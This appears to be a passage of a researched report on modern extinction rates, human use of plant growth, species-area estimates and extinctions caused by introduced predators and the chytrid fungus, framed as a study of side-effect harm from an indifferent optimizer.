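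Researchers commonly define a mass extinction as the loss of 75 per cent of species within two million years. Barnosky and colleagues calculated that land vertebrates could reach that point in 240 to 540 years if every threatened species died out within a century and losses then continued at the same pace. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, and losses continued at that pace, it would take between 4,450 and 11,330 years. Hatfield and colleagues point out that, for this to happen, species now considered safe would have to start disappearing just as quickly, which would probably require new threats. Nearly all the projections they reviewed predict many more extinctions, but none comes close to 75 per cent.

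### Extinctions missing from the list

Assessors have formally evaluated only about 7.5 per cent of known plant and animal species, according to Mongabay. They have covered almost all birds and mammals, but only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera include even one assessed species. The Red List's extinction count excludes losses of species that nobody has assessed. It also excludes the extinction debt, which is the species that still exist but will die out because of habitat already lost.

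Assessors also wait a long time before declaring a species extinct, because a mistake could end efforts to save the last survivors. The last confirmed sighting of the slender-billed curlew, a wading bird, was in Morocco in 1995, but the IUCN did not declare it extinct until 2025, so earlier counts of extinctions in the 1990s left it out. Counts for recent decades are therefore provisional, although Wiens and Saban argue that delays alone cannot explain a century-long slowdown.

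The delay in confirming extinctions matters most for amphibians. Ceballos and colleagues found 34 confirmed extinctions since 1500, but 148 when they included species that survive only in captivity or are possibly extinct. Older losses are missing too. All 66 extinct fishes and 32 of the 34 extinct amphibians in their table disappeared after 1900, probably because hardly anyone tracked either group before then.

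Other errors make the count of extinctions too high. While checking the list, Wiens and Saban learned that biologists had found two supposedly extinct genera alive, one of insects and one of snails. They add that such rediscoveries account for much of the change in lists of extinct species. Only about 45 per cent of the assessments of species listed as extinct mention a search for survivors.

The largest estimate of unrecorded losses comes from land snails. In 2022 Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine applied the share of land snail and slug species that had probably died out since 1500 to all two million known species. They estimated that 150,000 to 260,000 species had disappeared, compared with 882 extinctions on the Red List at the time. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* converts their estimate to 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) and notes that the upper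 figure may be too high.

Snails seem unusually vulnerable to extinction, which would make them a poor basis for such a calculation. Many live on a single island and cannot escape new predators. University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Island land snails' extinction rates as high as 80% or more* describes islands where most land snail species have died out after people cleared forests and brought in rats and predatory snails. A beetle that lives across half a continent does not face a similar risk. The estimate does show that the Red List can miss most losses in a poorly studied group, but the total for all species depends on how closely insects resemble snails in vulnerability, which nobody has measured.

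For birds, researchers can estimate the missing extinctions more directly. In *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) used New Zealand, where fossils give a nearly complete record of the birds that lived there before people arrived, to estimate how many species are missing from the records of less thoroughly studied islands. They simulated 1,000 possible sequences of extinctions for each group of islands to estimate when the birds disappeared, varying the date of human arrival and the number of undiscovered species. They concluded that 1,300 to 1,500 bird species, about 12 per cent of the total, had died out since the Late Pleistocene, and that more than half of these had left no trace.

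In their reconstruction, birds died out fastest around the year 1300, as people settled the eastern Pacific, at about 80 times the background rate. The Red List starts in 1500, so it leaves out these extinctions. Matthews (2026), in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*, makes the same point about the many other island species that died out before 1500. The peak that Saban and Wiens found around 1900 is therefore a peak within the written record. Birds probably had an earlier, higher peak, which would make the recent rate look even lower by comparison.

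Biologists call unrecorded extinctions "dark extinctions." *Dark extinctions in a rapidly changing world* (Essl, Dullinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten sources of gaps and bias in the records. The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* proposes assessing whole groups of species together and using measurable proxies for extinction risk, since experts cannot assess millions of species one at a time.

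The gaps also make it harder to recognise a mass extinction under way. A 2026 preprint, *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, combined different assumptions about how many animal species exist, how fast they are disappearing and how fast scientists discover new ones. In 49 per cent of the combinations, scientists would fail to recognise a mass extinction while it was happening.

### How far the multiple could be wrong

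Human activity has raised extinction rates whichever published background rate is used. Natural extinction could account for the recorded loss of birds only if the background rate were 26 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), which would mean that the average bird species lasts about 38,000 years. The highest fossil estimate for mammals implies more than 500,000 years, and estimates from family trees imply millions. The lowest extinction rate that Ceballos and colleagues calculated for any group is 5 times the background rate, for reptiles, amphibians and fishes since 1500. That estimate combines a high background rate with confirmed extinctions only, over centuries when almost nobody was recording the loss of such animals.

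A multiple of 1,000 requires both a background rate near 0.1 E/MSY and a present rate near 100. Researchers have evidence for each rate in some groups, but have not established both for life as a whole. The 2026 preprint puts the multiple between 20 and 8,343. Its estimates of present losses range from 0.004 to 0.053 per cent of species a year (40 to 530 E/MSY). That is only a 13-fold difference, so most of the remaining spread in the multiple must come from the background rate.

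The choice of background rate affects the estimated number of extinctions people have caused much less than it affects the multiple. At 2 E/MSY, about 11 of the 140 recorded bird extinctions would have happened anyway, so people caused about 129. At 0.1 E/MSY, people caused about 139. Using the lower rate makes the multiple twenty times as large, but it raises the number of extinctions people caused by less than a tenth.

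Unrecorded extinctions could change that number far more. Across all groups, the recorded total is about 1,000 species, while an estimate based on land snails is at least 150 times as large. Researchers could narrow the gap by checking random samples of insects and other invertebrates, including species that nobody suspects are extinct. Better records would also help settle whether extinction is speeding up now, which is hard to judge because assessors can take thirty years to declare a species extinct.

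## Does side-effect harm grow with the resources an optimizer uses?

Recorded extinctions may have peaked around 1900, but people have used far more land, food and timber since then. If the harm from an indifferent optimizer rose in step with the resources it used, extinctions should have kept rising too. Testing this requires measuring resource use in a way that matters to other species. Money is a poor measure, since a software company can double its sales without clearing a field. Plant growth is better, because almost every land animal eats plants or eats something that does.

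### How much plant growth people take

Plants burn some of the sugar they make to stay alive and turn the rest into leaves, wood, roots and seeds. Biologists call this remainder net primary production. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the growth that people harvest or prevent through land use. *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production* (Haberl, Erb and Krausmann, 2014) defines it as potential growth, which is what natural vegetation would produce if nobody used the land, minus the growth left in the ecosystem after harvest. Researchers usually express HANPP as a share of potential growth.

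Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 10 tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer replaces it with wheat, which grows 8 tonnes, and harvests 6, leaving 2 for other species. People have appropriated 8 of the forest's 10 tonnes, or 80 per cent, because 2 no longer grow and the farmer took 6. If fertiliser and irrigation raise the wheat's growth to 12 tonnes and the farmer takes 10, appropriation is still 80 per cent, because other species still get only 2 tonnes.

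Researchers can't observe the forest that would have stood on a wheat field, so they simulate it with a computer model of how plants grow in a given climate. They take harvests from farming and forestry statistics and add estimates for straw, roots and felled branches, which the statistics mostly leave out. For pasture, they estimate how much the livestock ate. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) lists models whose estimates of this potential growth for the year 2000 range from about 60 to 78 billion tonnes of carbon.

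The choice of definition matters even more. In 1986 the ecologist Peter Vitousek and his colleagues published three estimates for the 1970s, ranging from 3 to 39 per cent. The table compares them with an estimate that uses the definition above.

| What counts as appropriated | Share of potential growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that people and their livestock use directly | 3% | 1970s |
| The same, plus all growth on cropland and tree plantations, logging waste, land clearing and fires that people start | 27% | 1970s |
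| The same, plus growth lost through land conversion | 39% | 1970s |
| Potential growth minus the growth left after harvest | 24% | 2000 |

Haberl and colleagues report that a recalculation with much richer data for 2000 confirmed all three of the 1986 estimates, so the estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions. The last definition is the most useful for asking what other species lose, though it still counts some growth that those species get back, such as crop roots, unused straw and the dung of grazing animals. According to a calculation in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, these returns came to 30 per cent of the harvest in 2000.

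### Growth without a matching rise in land use

Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) found in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* that appropriation rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year between 1910 and 2005, or from 13 to 25 per cent of potential plant growth. Over the same period, the human population nearly quadrupled and economic output grew 17-fold. When the researchers varied their most uncertain assumptions, the increase in appropriation ranged from 99 to 129 per cent.

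Higher crop yields explain most of the difference. Early in the century, cropland produced only about half as much plant growth as natural vegetation would have, but by 2005 it produced about four-fifths as much. Farmers nearly doubled the area of cropland, yet the total plant growth lost on it fell slightly. People also replaced firewood with fossil fuels and draught animals with tractors. In Austria before 1950, feeding draught animals took 15 to 20 per cent of farmland.

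Farmers raised yields to get bigger harvests, not to spare wildlife, but as a side effect each person's food needed less land. An indifferent optimizer can therefore cause less harm per unit of output by becoming more efficient. Some of the harm also shifted to forms that HANPP does not measure. The irrigated area doubled in 50 years, and people doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen, the kind in fertiliser, in the environment.

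How much efficiency limits harm also depends on what else the optimizer wants. Krausmann and colleagues projected that human appropriation of plant growth would reach only 27 to 29 per cent by 2050 if past trends continued, but 44 per cent if people also grew crops and timber for energy on the largest scale under discussion.

### The newest estimates

Matej and colleagues estimated appropriation in 2020 at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19 per cent of potential growth. Their harvest figure is almost the same as the older study's figure for 2005, at a little over 10 billion tonnes. Nearly all the difference between the two totals is in the growth that land use prevents, which is about 4.4 billion tonnes in the older study and 1.4 billion in the newer one. Rising yields may account for some of that difference, but the studies also used different vegetation models and land maps, so the lower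 total does not establish a fall since 2005.

In 2020 people used about 84 million, or 64 per cent, of the 132 million square kilometres of land that Matej and colleagues mapped. Grazing took 47 million, forestry 20 million, crops 16 million, and towns and roads less than 2 million. Cropland covered 12 per cent of the mapped land but accounted for half of all appropriation.

Researchers who study planetary boundaries, proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth, instead use plant growth in the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, as their baseline. According to *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*, plants then grew about 55 billion tonnes a year, and the limit on human appropriation is about 10 per cent of that. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites a 2023 assessment by Richardson and colleagues that put appropriation at 30 per cent,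 above the 20 per cent at which they consider the risk high. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, a summary of the annual assessment of the boundaries, also gives 30 per cent.

The 2026 edition gives 21 per cent, according to its companion website, built by Globaïa. People cannot have cut their use of plants by almost a third in a year. Dividing the 11.7 billion tonnes that Matej and colleagues found by 55 billion also gives 21 per cent, so a change of dataset would explain the drop.

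In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that people weigh about 390 million tonnes in total, domesticated mammals 630 million and wild mammals 60 million, most of it in the sea. People and domesticated mammals therefore make up about 94 per cent of the total weight of mammals. In a 2025 study the group estimated that wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes around 1850, about as much as people and domesticated mammals together at that time.

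Wild mammals have thus lost more than half their combined weight since 1850, while the Red List counts in the previous section imply that about 1.4 per cent of mammal species have died out since 1500. The number of animals has fallen by a much larger share than the number of species. Much of the lost weight was not a side effect, though, because it came from whalers killing whales for oil and meat.

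### From lost habitat to lost species

Larger areas hold more species, but the number of species grows more slowly than the area. Ecologists describe this species–area relation with the formula S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant that depends on the region and the group of organisms, and z sets how quickly the number of species rises with area. Researchers often use a z of about 0.25 for islands and isolated patches of habitat.

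To predict the effect of clearing, they apply the formula to a shrinking habitat. If people leave a tenth of the habitat and z is 0.25, c cancels out and the share of species that remains is 0.1^0.25, or 56 per cent. The other 44 per cent die out. The next table gives the predicted losses for other amounts of clearing and other values of z.

| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
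|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Under the species-area formula, each further hectare cleared eliminates more species than the one before. At a z of 0.25, clearing the first half of a habitat eliminates 16 per cent of its species, while clearing the last tenth eliminates 56 per cent.

A species that disappears from one region may survive in another, so a global forecast should count only species that live nowhere else. In 1995 Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins applied the species-area relation to the forests of eastern North America, where settlers had cleared about half the tree cover by the late 19th century. Around 160 bird species lived there, but only about 28 were largely confined to the region. The formula predicts that 16 per cent of those 28, or four to five species, would die out, and four had. One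 of the four was the passenger pigeon, which hunters wiped out, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks.

### Does the formula overestimate extinction?

In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in Nature that running the species–area formula backwards to predict extinctions from habitat loss almost always gives too many. Researchers building a species–area curve count a species once they find one individual, but the species goes extinct only when every individual is gone. If ten trees of a species stand at random points in a forest, a surveyor has to cover 9 per cent of the forest, on average, to find the first, while a logger has to clear 91 per cent to cut down the last.

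He and Hubbell proposed counting the species that live only inside the cleared area. Using maps of forest plots and the ranges of songbirds in the United States, they found that the usual method could overestimate losses by more than 160 per cent. They added that habitat loss was still a real and growing threat.

Henrique Pereira, Luís Borda-de-Água and Inês Martins replied in 2012 that the result depends on the shape of the clearing. If loggers work inwards from the edges and leave one compact block, the block contains about as many species as the curve gives for an area of that size, so the usual method is right. If they start in the middle and leave a ring, the surviving forest covers more varied ground and keeps more species. This is the pattern that suits He and Hubbell's method.

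Another objection is that counting the species confined to the cleared area captures only the immediate losses. Twenty monkeys left in a small wood are not extinct, but the population may not last. In 2013, Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski simulated many species in changing landscapes and found that even the ordinary species–area relation predicted too few extinctions where little habitat remained, in scattered fragments. The formula can therefore exaggerate immediate losses, as He and Hubbell argue, but it does not necessarily exaggerate the eventual loss.

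Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues (2023), in *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change*, tried using plant growth instead of area to predict species losses. They divided the land into squares 20 kilometres wide and measured how the number of bird, mammal and amphibian species rose with plant growth in wilderness. For the squares that people use, they predicted the number of species from potential growth and again from the growth that people leave, and took the difference as the expected loss. They compared this loss with a separate estimate of the species that had disappeared from each square or were under threat.

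The places with the highest predicted losses also tended to have the highest documented losses, with a correlation of 0.68 for mammals, 0.60 for amphibians and 0.57 for birds. Harm therefore rises with appropriation across places. But the researchers acknowledge that squares with many species have more to lose, which would produce some correlation by itself. Farming also brings pesticides and breaks up habitat, so the result does not show that lost food caused the losses. The model usually predicted fewer losses than the comparison data showed. The researchers suspect this is partly because those data are too high, since some threatened species will survive.

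### Extinctions that clearing has already caused

Clearing a forest often drives species extinct long after the clearing ends. A small population can survive for decades before disease, inbreeding or a few bad breeding seasons wipe it out. Species in this position make up the extinction debt. The Alagoas foliage-gleaner was one of them until it died out, decades after people had cleared most of its forest.

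In 1999, Thomas Brooks, Stuart Pimm and Joseph Oyugi used birds in fragments of Kenya's Kakamega forest to estimate how quickly isolated fragments lose species. They concluded that a fragment of about 1,000 hectares suffers half of its eventual extinctions in its first 50 years of isolation. At that rate, forests that people broke up in 1980 would still have slightly more than half of their extinctions to come.

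He and Hubbell considered most of the extinction debt a sampling artefact. Researchers had found fewer extinctions than the species–area relation predicted and counted the shortfall as species still waiting to die out, when the relation might have been wrong. The criticism is fair up to a point, and it applies at least partly to the Kenyan estimate, because the researchers used the same relation to predict how many species each fragment would eventually lose. The foliage-gleaner proves that such debts exist, but one species is not enough to estimate the total.

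### Why did recorded extinctions fall while resource use rose?

The species–area relation connects total habitat lost with total species lost. The number of extinctions per decade should therefore depend on how much more habitat people take in that decade, not on how much they already use. Farmers who plough the same fields for two centuries cause few new extinctions there after the species doomed by the original clearing have died out.

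By this measure, pressure kept rising. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that human appropriation rose from 13 to 18 per cent of potential plant growth between 1910 and 1950, and to 25 per cent by 2005, a steady rate of about one percentage point every eight years. If extinctions were proportional to new resource use, they would have continued at a steady rate. If they followed the species–area curve, which steepens as habitat shrinks, they would have sped up. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions slowed after 1900, which fits neither pattern.

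The economy became 17 times as large while appropriation only doubled, so nobody should expect 17 times as many extinctions. More efficient land use can explain why extinctions did not soar, but they fell even though appropriation rose, which efficiency cannot explain.

The Reducing Suffering essay suggests that other species may have lost less food than the doubling implies. In Krausmann and colleagues' model, extra carbon dioxide in the air raised potential plant growth from 52 to 59 billion tonnes between 1910 and 2005. Subtracting appropriation leaves other species about 45 billion tonnes in 1910 and 44 billion in 2005. But the extra growth is uncertain. Haberl and colleagues cite satellite estimates in which global plant growth barely changed between 1982 and 2009, while the models showed it rising. Some plant growth is also less useful to wildlife. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity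 loss* points out that fields and plantations usually contain a single crop, which cannot support most of the species that lived in the forest it replaced.

The loss of the most vulnerable island species explains the fall better. Rats, cats and hunters needed very little plant growth to wipe out birds that had evolved without predators. Colonists caused a burst of extinctions when they reached each group of islands, and the burst ended when the most vulnerable species were gone. The wave of bird extinctions around 1300 that Cooke and colleagues reconstructed fits this explanation, since the settlers of the eastern Pacific can have used only a tiny share of the world's plant growth.

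Conservation has saved some birds and mammals, but it cannot be the main reason for a decline in extinctions that began in the early 20th century, when there was little conservation. Delays in extinction and its confirmation are harder to rule out. Land clearing on continents expanded greatly after 1950, so many of the species it doomed may still be alive, and assessors can take decades to confirm that the others are gone. These delays cannot explain why the earlier island losses ended, but they could hide a new rise on the continents. Mongabay describes a rise in extinctions linked to habitat loss, which supports this possibility.

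### Proportion, threshold or place

Historically, extinctions have not risen in simple proportion to resource use, and there is little support for a single worldwide threshold. The 10 per cent limit on appropriation is one proposal, but *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit of 47 per cent from an estimate that people could not harvest the other 53 per cent of potential growth. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* proposes keeping 50 to 60 per cent of the land largely intact. These limits differ because they describe either what the Earth's systems need or what people can reach, and none is a measured point at which extinctions rise sharply.

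An individual species can survive habitat loss up to a threshold. The Xerces blue butterfly survived construction in San Francisco until builders covered the last of its dunes, and building in Chicago would not have harmed it. Because species reach their thresholds at different points, total extinctions rise along a gradually steepening curve rather than in a sudden jump.

The evidence therefore best supports a relation in which harm depends on where the resources come from, and losses within each place accelerate as people use up what is left. Suppose two valleys of equal size each have 100 species that live nowhere else. At a z of 0.25, clearing half of each valley eliminates about 32 species in total, while clearing all of one valley eliminates 100. If the species in one valley also lived elsewhere, clearing that valley would eliminate none of them.

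The real world has similar contrasts. Matej and colleagues found that people took 36 per cent of potential plant growth in Europe in 2020 and only 14 per cent in Latin America. Yet Reiter and colleagues' model predicts some of the heaviest losses in large parts of Central and South America, because many more species live there.

Trade separates the people who use resources from the species harmed by that use. Wang and colleagues estimate that internationally traded goods and services accounted for 30 per cent of global appropriation in 2017, and that Japan's consumption required more than five times as much appropriation as occurred on its own land. A country can reduce appropriation at home by importing food, so a forecaster then has to look for the extinctions in the exporting country.

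Where an optimizer operates affects how much harm it does only while it leaves some places alone. In 2020 about 36 per cent of the land was still wilderness, much of it desert, tundra or remote forest that was hardly worth farming. People had not set most of it aside for other species, and an agent that could profit from sand or frozen ground would have had no reason to leave those areas alone.

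## How do rats, fungi and other organisms spread by trade cause extinctions nobody wanted?

In June 1918 the steamship Makambo ran aground at Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, and black rats got ashore. Within about a decade, five kinds of bird found nowhere else had died out, although most of the island's forest was still standing. Clearing land harms the species living there, but the organisms people carry with them can also spread and harm species in places nobody uses. The shipowners would have earned just as much if the island had had no birds, so the extinctions were side-effect harm.

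### From cargo to extinction

Rats board ships for the food, insects travel in timber and soil, and the water ships carry for balance contains larvae. IPBES's *Media Release* on its 2023 assessment of invasive species points out that people have also released many species on purpose. In 1977 officials released a predatory snail on the Pacific island of Moorea to kill another introduced snail that was eating crops. The predator ate the native tree snails instead, and within about ten years all seven native species had disappeared from the wild.

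Most organisms that arrive somewhere new die out, whether from the wrong climate, too little food or the lack of a mate. The species that establish themselves tend to arrive repeatedly or to need very few founders, and for rats one pregnant female can be enough.

Introduced species multiply fastest where their prey has never faced anything like them. Hawaii and New Zealand had no native ground-hunting mammals, and many of their birds nested on the ground. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, house mice eat albatross chicks alive, although the chicks weigh at least a hundred times as much. The chicks sit still because nothing on the island attacked them in the nest before the mice arrived.

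Extinction usually also requires that the predator can survive without its prey, as the sailors who ate Steller's sea cow could. Suppose 1,000 birds live on an island, breeding adds a fifth to their number each year, and rats then eat 30 per cent of the total. After one year 840 birds remain, and within 40 years there are none. The birds would recover if the rats took less than a sixth of them each year, but rats also eat seeds, insects and crabs, so they remain numerous as the birds decline and keep eating whatever eggs they find.

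The extinction of a native parakeet on Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, was close to an experiment. The parakeets had lived alongside cats for about 60 years. In 1879 sealers released rabbits, which gave the cats plenty to eat in winter, when the seabirds were away. The cats multiplied, and by 1891 the parakeets were gone.

A disease can persist in the same way. A germ that infects only one species tends to fade out when too few animals are left to pass it on. If it also infects a common species that tolerates it, known as a reservoir host, it can keep infecting the rare species until none are left. In Hawaii, introduced birds carry avian malaria and introduced mosquitoes spread it to native birds. Szabo and colleagues explain that introduced pigs worsen the problem because their foraging alters the forest in ways that let the mosquitoes spread.

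### The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam, a United States territory in the western Pacific, had only one native snake, a small, blind burrower. Brown tree snakes arrived soon after the Second World War, probably hidden in military cargo. Genetic comparisons trace them to Manus, an island off New Guinea that had been an American base. Nobody knows how many arrived, but it was probably a handful.

The snakes spread slowly north from the harbour area, and the forest birds disappeared from each place in the same order. Investigators first suspected pesticides or disease but found little sign of either. In the 1980s the ecologist Julie Savidge set out traps baited with live birds. Snakes took many of the birds in areas where wild birds had vanished, but few or none where wild birds were still common.

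In 2003 Gary Wiles and colleagues analysed surveys from 1976 to 1998 and concluded that brown tree snakes had severely affected 17 of Guam's 18 native bird species. Along the roads they surveyed, the affected species took an average of nine years to decline by 90 per cent. The Guam flycatcher is extinct. The Guam rail and kingfisher survived only because biologists took some of the last birds into captivity.

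When the birds ran out, the snakes survived on lizards and rats, including species that people had also introduced. Young snakes can live on small lizards alone. At their peak, there were as many as 100 snakes per hectare in places.

The losses spread beyond birds. Many of Guam's trees relied on birds to carry their seeds, and a 2017 study estimated that the number of new seedlings of two common tree species had fallen by 61 to 92 per cent. Spiders, which birds had eaten or competed with, became up to 40 times as abundant as on nearby islands. Snakes climbing on power lines and equipment also caused more than 1,600 power cuts between 1978 and 1997. None of this served the military's aim of moving supplies.

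### How many extinctions do introduced predators explain?

*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links 30 species of introduced mammal predator to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 species are 58 per cent of the known modern extinctions in the three groups. The same predators threaten another 596 species. By contrast, Szabo and colleagues know of no bird species lost to a natural catastrophe since 1500, and of only one subspecies, a wren that lived on a Mexican island where a volcano erupted.

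IPBES found that invasive species were a major factor in 60 per cent of recorded plant and animal extinctions and the only driver in 16 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is far higher than the 34 per cent that Peh and Bird found on the Red List. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) reports that invasive species contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions, or a third. Leaving out species whose cause of extinction is unknown would raise the percentage, which may explain much of the gap. According to the same article, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out native species.

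Many of these attributions rest on expert judgement. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (Wallach and Lundgren, 2025) examined Australia, where experts blame red foxes and cats for 68 per cent of mammal extinctions. For 35 per cent of the lost populations blamed on foxes, Wallach and Lundgren found that the last record predates the foxes' earliest estimated arrival. For cats the figure was 1 per cent. For about three-quarters of the threatened species blamed on foxes and four-fifths of those blamed on cats, they found no field study with data on both predator and prey that supported the attribution. Where researchers had counted both, threatened mammals were scarcer where there were more foxes, but there was no such pattern for cats.

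Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) published a rebuttal in the same journal in January. The Biodiversity Council's press release for it, *Leading scientists refute invasive species denialism* (2026), describes several lines of strong evidence that the two predators were the main cause of most of Australia's 40 mammal extinctions since 1788.

Wallach and Lundgren are right that expert opinions, however many, are not the same as field studies, but their tests are weak in places. In a thinly surveyed country, a population can survive for decades after its last record. Counts of predators and prey living side by side leave out the species that predators have already eliminated. Geography provides better evidence. The burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, vanished from the Australian mainland but survived on a few islands without foxes or cats. The percentages for Australia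 are therefore less certain than they look, but there is strong evidence that introduced predators can eliminate a species. It includes Guam and Lord Howe Island, where the dates of the predators' arrival and the species' loss match closely.

### The fungus that killed frogs in untouched forests

Frogs began disappearing from mountain streams in Queensland, Australia, in 1979. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* (2004) describes extinctions or major declines of at least 14 species in undisturbed rainforest, beginning in the south and reaching the Wet Tropics in the north between 1990 and 1995. In *Witnessing extinction in real time* (2018), the biologist Karen Lips recalls returning to a protected forest in Panama in December 1996 and finding frogs dying in her hands, though the weather was good and the forest was intact.

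The cause was chytridiomycosis, a disease that scientists first described in 1998. A microscopic fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, grows in the skin, through which amphibians absorb water and salts. A heavy infection disrupts the balance of salts in the blood until the heart stops. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* (2022) reports that researchers had found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they had sampled. Many of those species tolerate the infection. In Australia, for example, the common eastern froglet carries the fungus and passes it to the much rarer corroboree frogs.

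In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that the fungal disease chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species over the past half-century, including 90 presumed extinct. Declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone knew the disease existed. Only 12 per cent of the affected species showed signs of recovery.

Lambert, Womack and 12 co-authors (2020) tried and failed to reproduce these results. Scheele's team had graded the evidence for each species. About 12 per cent of the cases relied on expert opinion alone, 84 per cent on circumstantial evidence and 5 per cent on sampling before and after the decline. When Lambert's team regraded the evidence from the published data, more than half of the grades changed, many of them to expert opinion only. More than three-quarters of the 23 species with the best evidence could not be clearly confirmed.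 Some of the cited references also attributed declines to other threats, such as habitat loss.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, replied that the critics had used only four columns of data, while the grades also drew on 454 references and on specialists who knew the species. They pointed out that the critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented declines, including the collapse of salamanders in northern Europe. Older references inevitably gave other causes. For example, a 1989 paper noted that corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later research showed that the fungus was involved.

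The reply explains why a reanalysis of the published table would miss evidence, but outsiders still can't check the grades. An earlier study, *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011), found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of the threatened or extinct species that the Red List described as at risk from it. Assessors had listed it for the others as a precaution. The figure of 501 is therefore best read as an informed estimate, though neither group of critics doubts that the fungus has devastated some species.

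### How trade carried the fungus

Hospitals around the world imported African clawed frogs from the 1930s for pregnancy tests, because a female lays eggs when injected with a pregnant woman's urine. In 2004 Ché Weldon and colleagues reported finding the amphibian chytrid fungus in a clawed frog preserved in 1938, and proposed that this trade had spread the fungus from Africa.

Genetic evidence later suggested that the fungus came from Asia. In 2018 Simon O'Hanlon and colleagues compared the genomes of 234 samples from around the world and found the greatest variety on the Korean peninsula, a sign that the fungus had lived there longest. They dated the expansion of the most destructive lineage to the early 20th century, when international trade in amphibians was growing. They also found the fungus in animals that dealers were still selling. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*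 (2013) also describes infections in pet shops.

Farmed bullfrogs also spread the chytrid fungus. In 2012 Lisa Schloegel and colleagues reported finding a strain from Brazil in a bullfrog sold at a market in the United States. Researchers in Brazil have since argued that this strain originated there rather than in Asia, and that the trade in frog meat carried it abroad.

Matching dates and infected cargo are strong evidence that trade spread the fungus between continents, but they seldom identify the shipment that started a particular outbreak. On Mallorca, however, researchers in 2008 traced the local strain of the fungus to endangered Mallorcan midwife toads that conservationists had bred in captivity near infected clawed frogs from South Africa and then released.

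Governments can restrict trade that they know could spread a harmful organism. In 2016, after a related fungus from Asia had killed almost all the fire salamanders at a site in the Netherlands, the United States banned imports of 201 salamander species that might carry it.

### How this differs from clearing land

The harm from farming depends on which land farmers take and how much, so a forecaster who knows the area of a forest and the species confined to it can roughly estimate the losses. No such estimate would have worked for Guam, because the harm depended on whether a snake was hiding in the cargo, and even a larger shipment without one would have done none of this damage.

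The amount of trade still matters, because each shipment is another chance for a species to get through. IPBES estimates that people establish about 200 alien species in new places every year. In 2004 Tim Blackburn and colleagues compared 220 oceanic islands and found that native bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established since Europeans arrived. The link was stronger for birds that lived on only one island or island group. This is a correlation, and islands with more predators may also have had more settlers, hunters and farms.

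Among the birds that were still alive, Blackburn's team found no such relation between the number of introduced predators and the share of species under threat. This is further evidence that the most vulnerable island birds had already died out and that other threats had become more important.

Stopping the trade that introduced a species does not stop the harm. Some wild plants and animals can return to a field that farmers abandon, but the snakes on Guam would have kept spreading even if every ship had stopped calling there in 1960. Queensland's surviving frogs still carry the fungus. Some of this harm was also impossible to foresee. A builder can see that he is covering a sand dune, but before 1998 a frog dealer could not have known that he was spreading a disease nobody had described.

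### A few species cause most of the losses

Most introductions do little harm. The table uses the figures from the 2023 IPBES assessment.

| Group of species | Number | Share of established alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Alien species that people have established somewhere | More than 37,000 | 100% |
| Those with evidence of harm to nature or people | More than 3,500 | About 9% |
| Those responsible for local extinctions | At least 218 | About 0.6% |

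The shares would be lower if the table included the many species that arrived and died out. They also vary by group. About 6 per cent of alien plants are harmful, compared with 14 per cent of alien vertebrates and 22 per cent of alien invertebrates.

Together the 218 alien species caused more than 1,200 local extinctions, in which a native species disappeared from a place but not necessarily from the world. That averages about one local extinction for every 30 established alien species, though most caused none.

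A few of the most harmful species do much more damage than the rest. Of the 142 extinctions that Doherty and colleagues linked to predators, rats and other rodents contributed to 75 and cats to 63, with some extinctions counted under both. Pigs, dogs, red foxes and small Indian mongooses contributed to 9 to 11 each. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (2016) compared 12 groups of introduced mammals and found that rats, cats, pigs, and the group containing mongooses, stoats and their relatives accounted for most of the variation in losses on islands.

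These numbers look heavy-tailed, but nobody appears to have published a fitted curve for extinctions per introduced species. In 2011, Juliann Aukema and colleagues fitted curves for the money that foreign forest insects cost the United States. They had good estimates for only a few of the worst pests, so they used curves in which most species cost little and a few cost a great deal. They estimated a 32 per cent chance that another highly destructive wood-boring insect would arrive within ten years.

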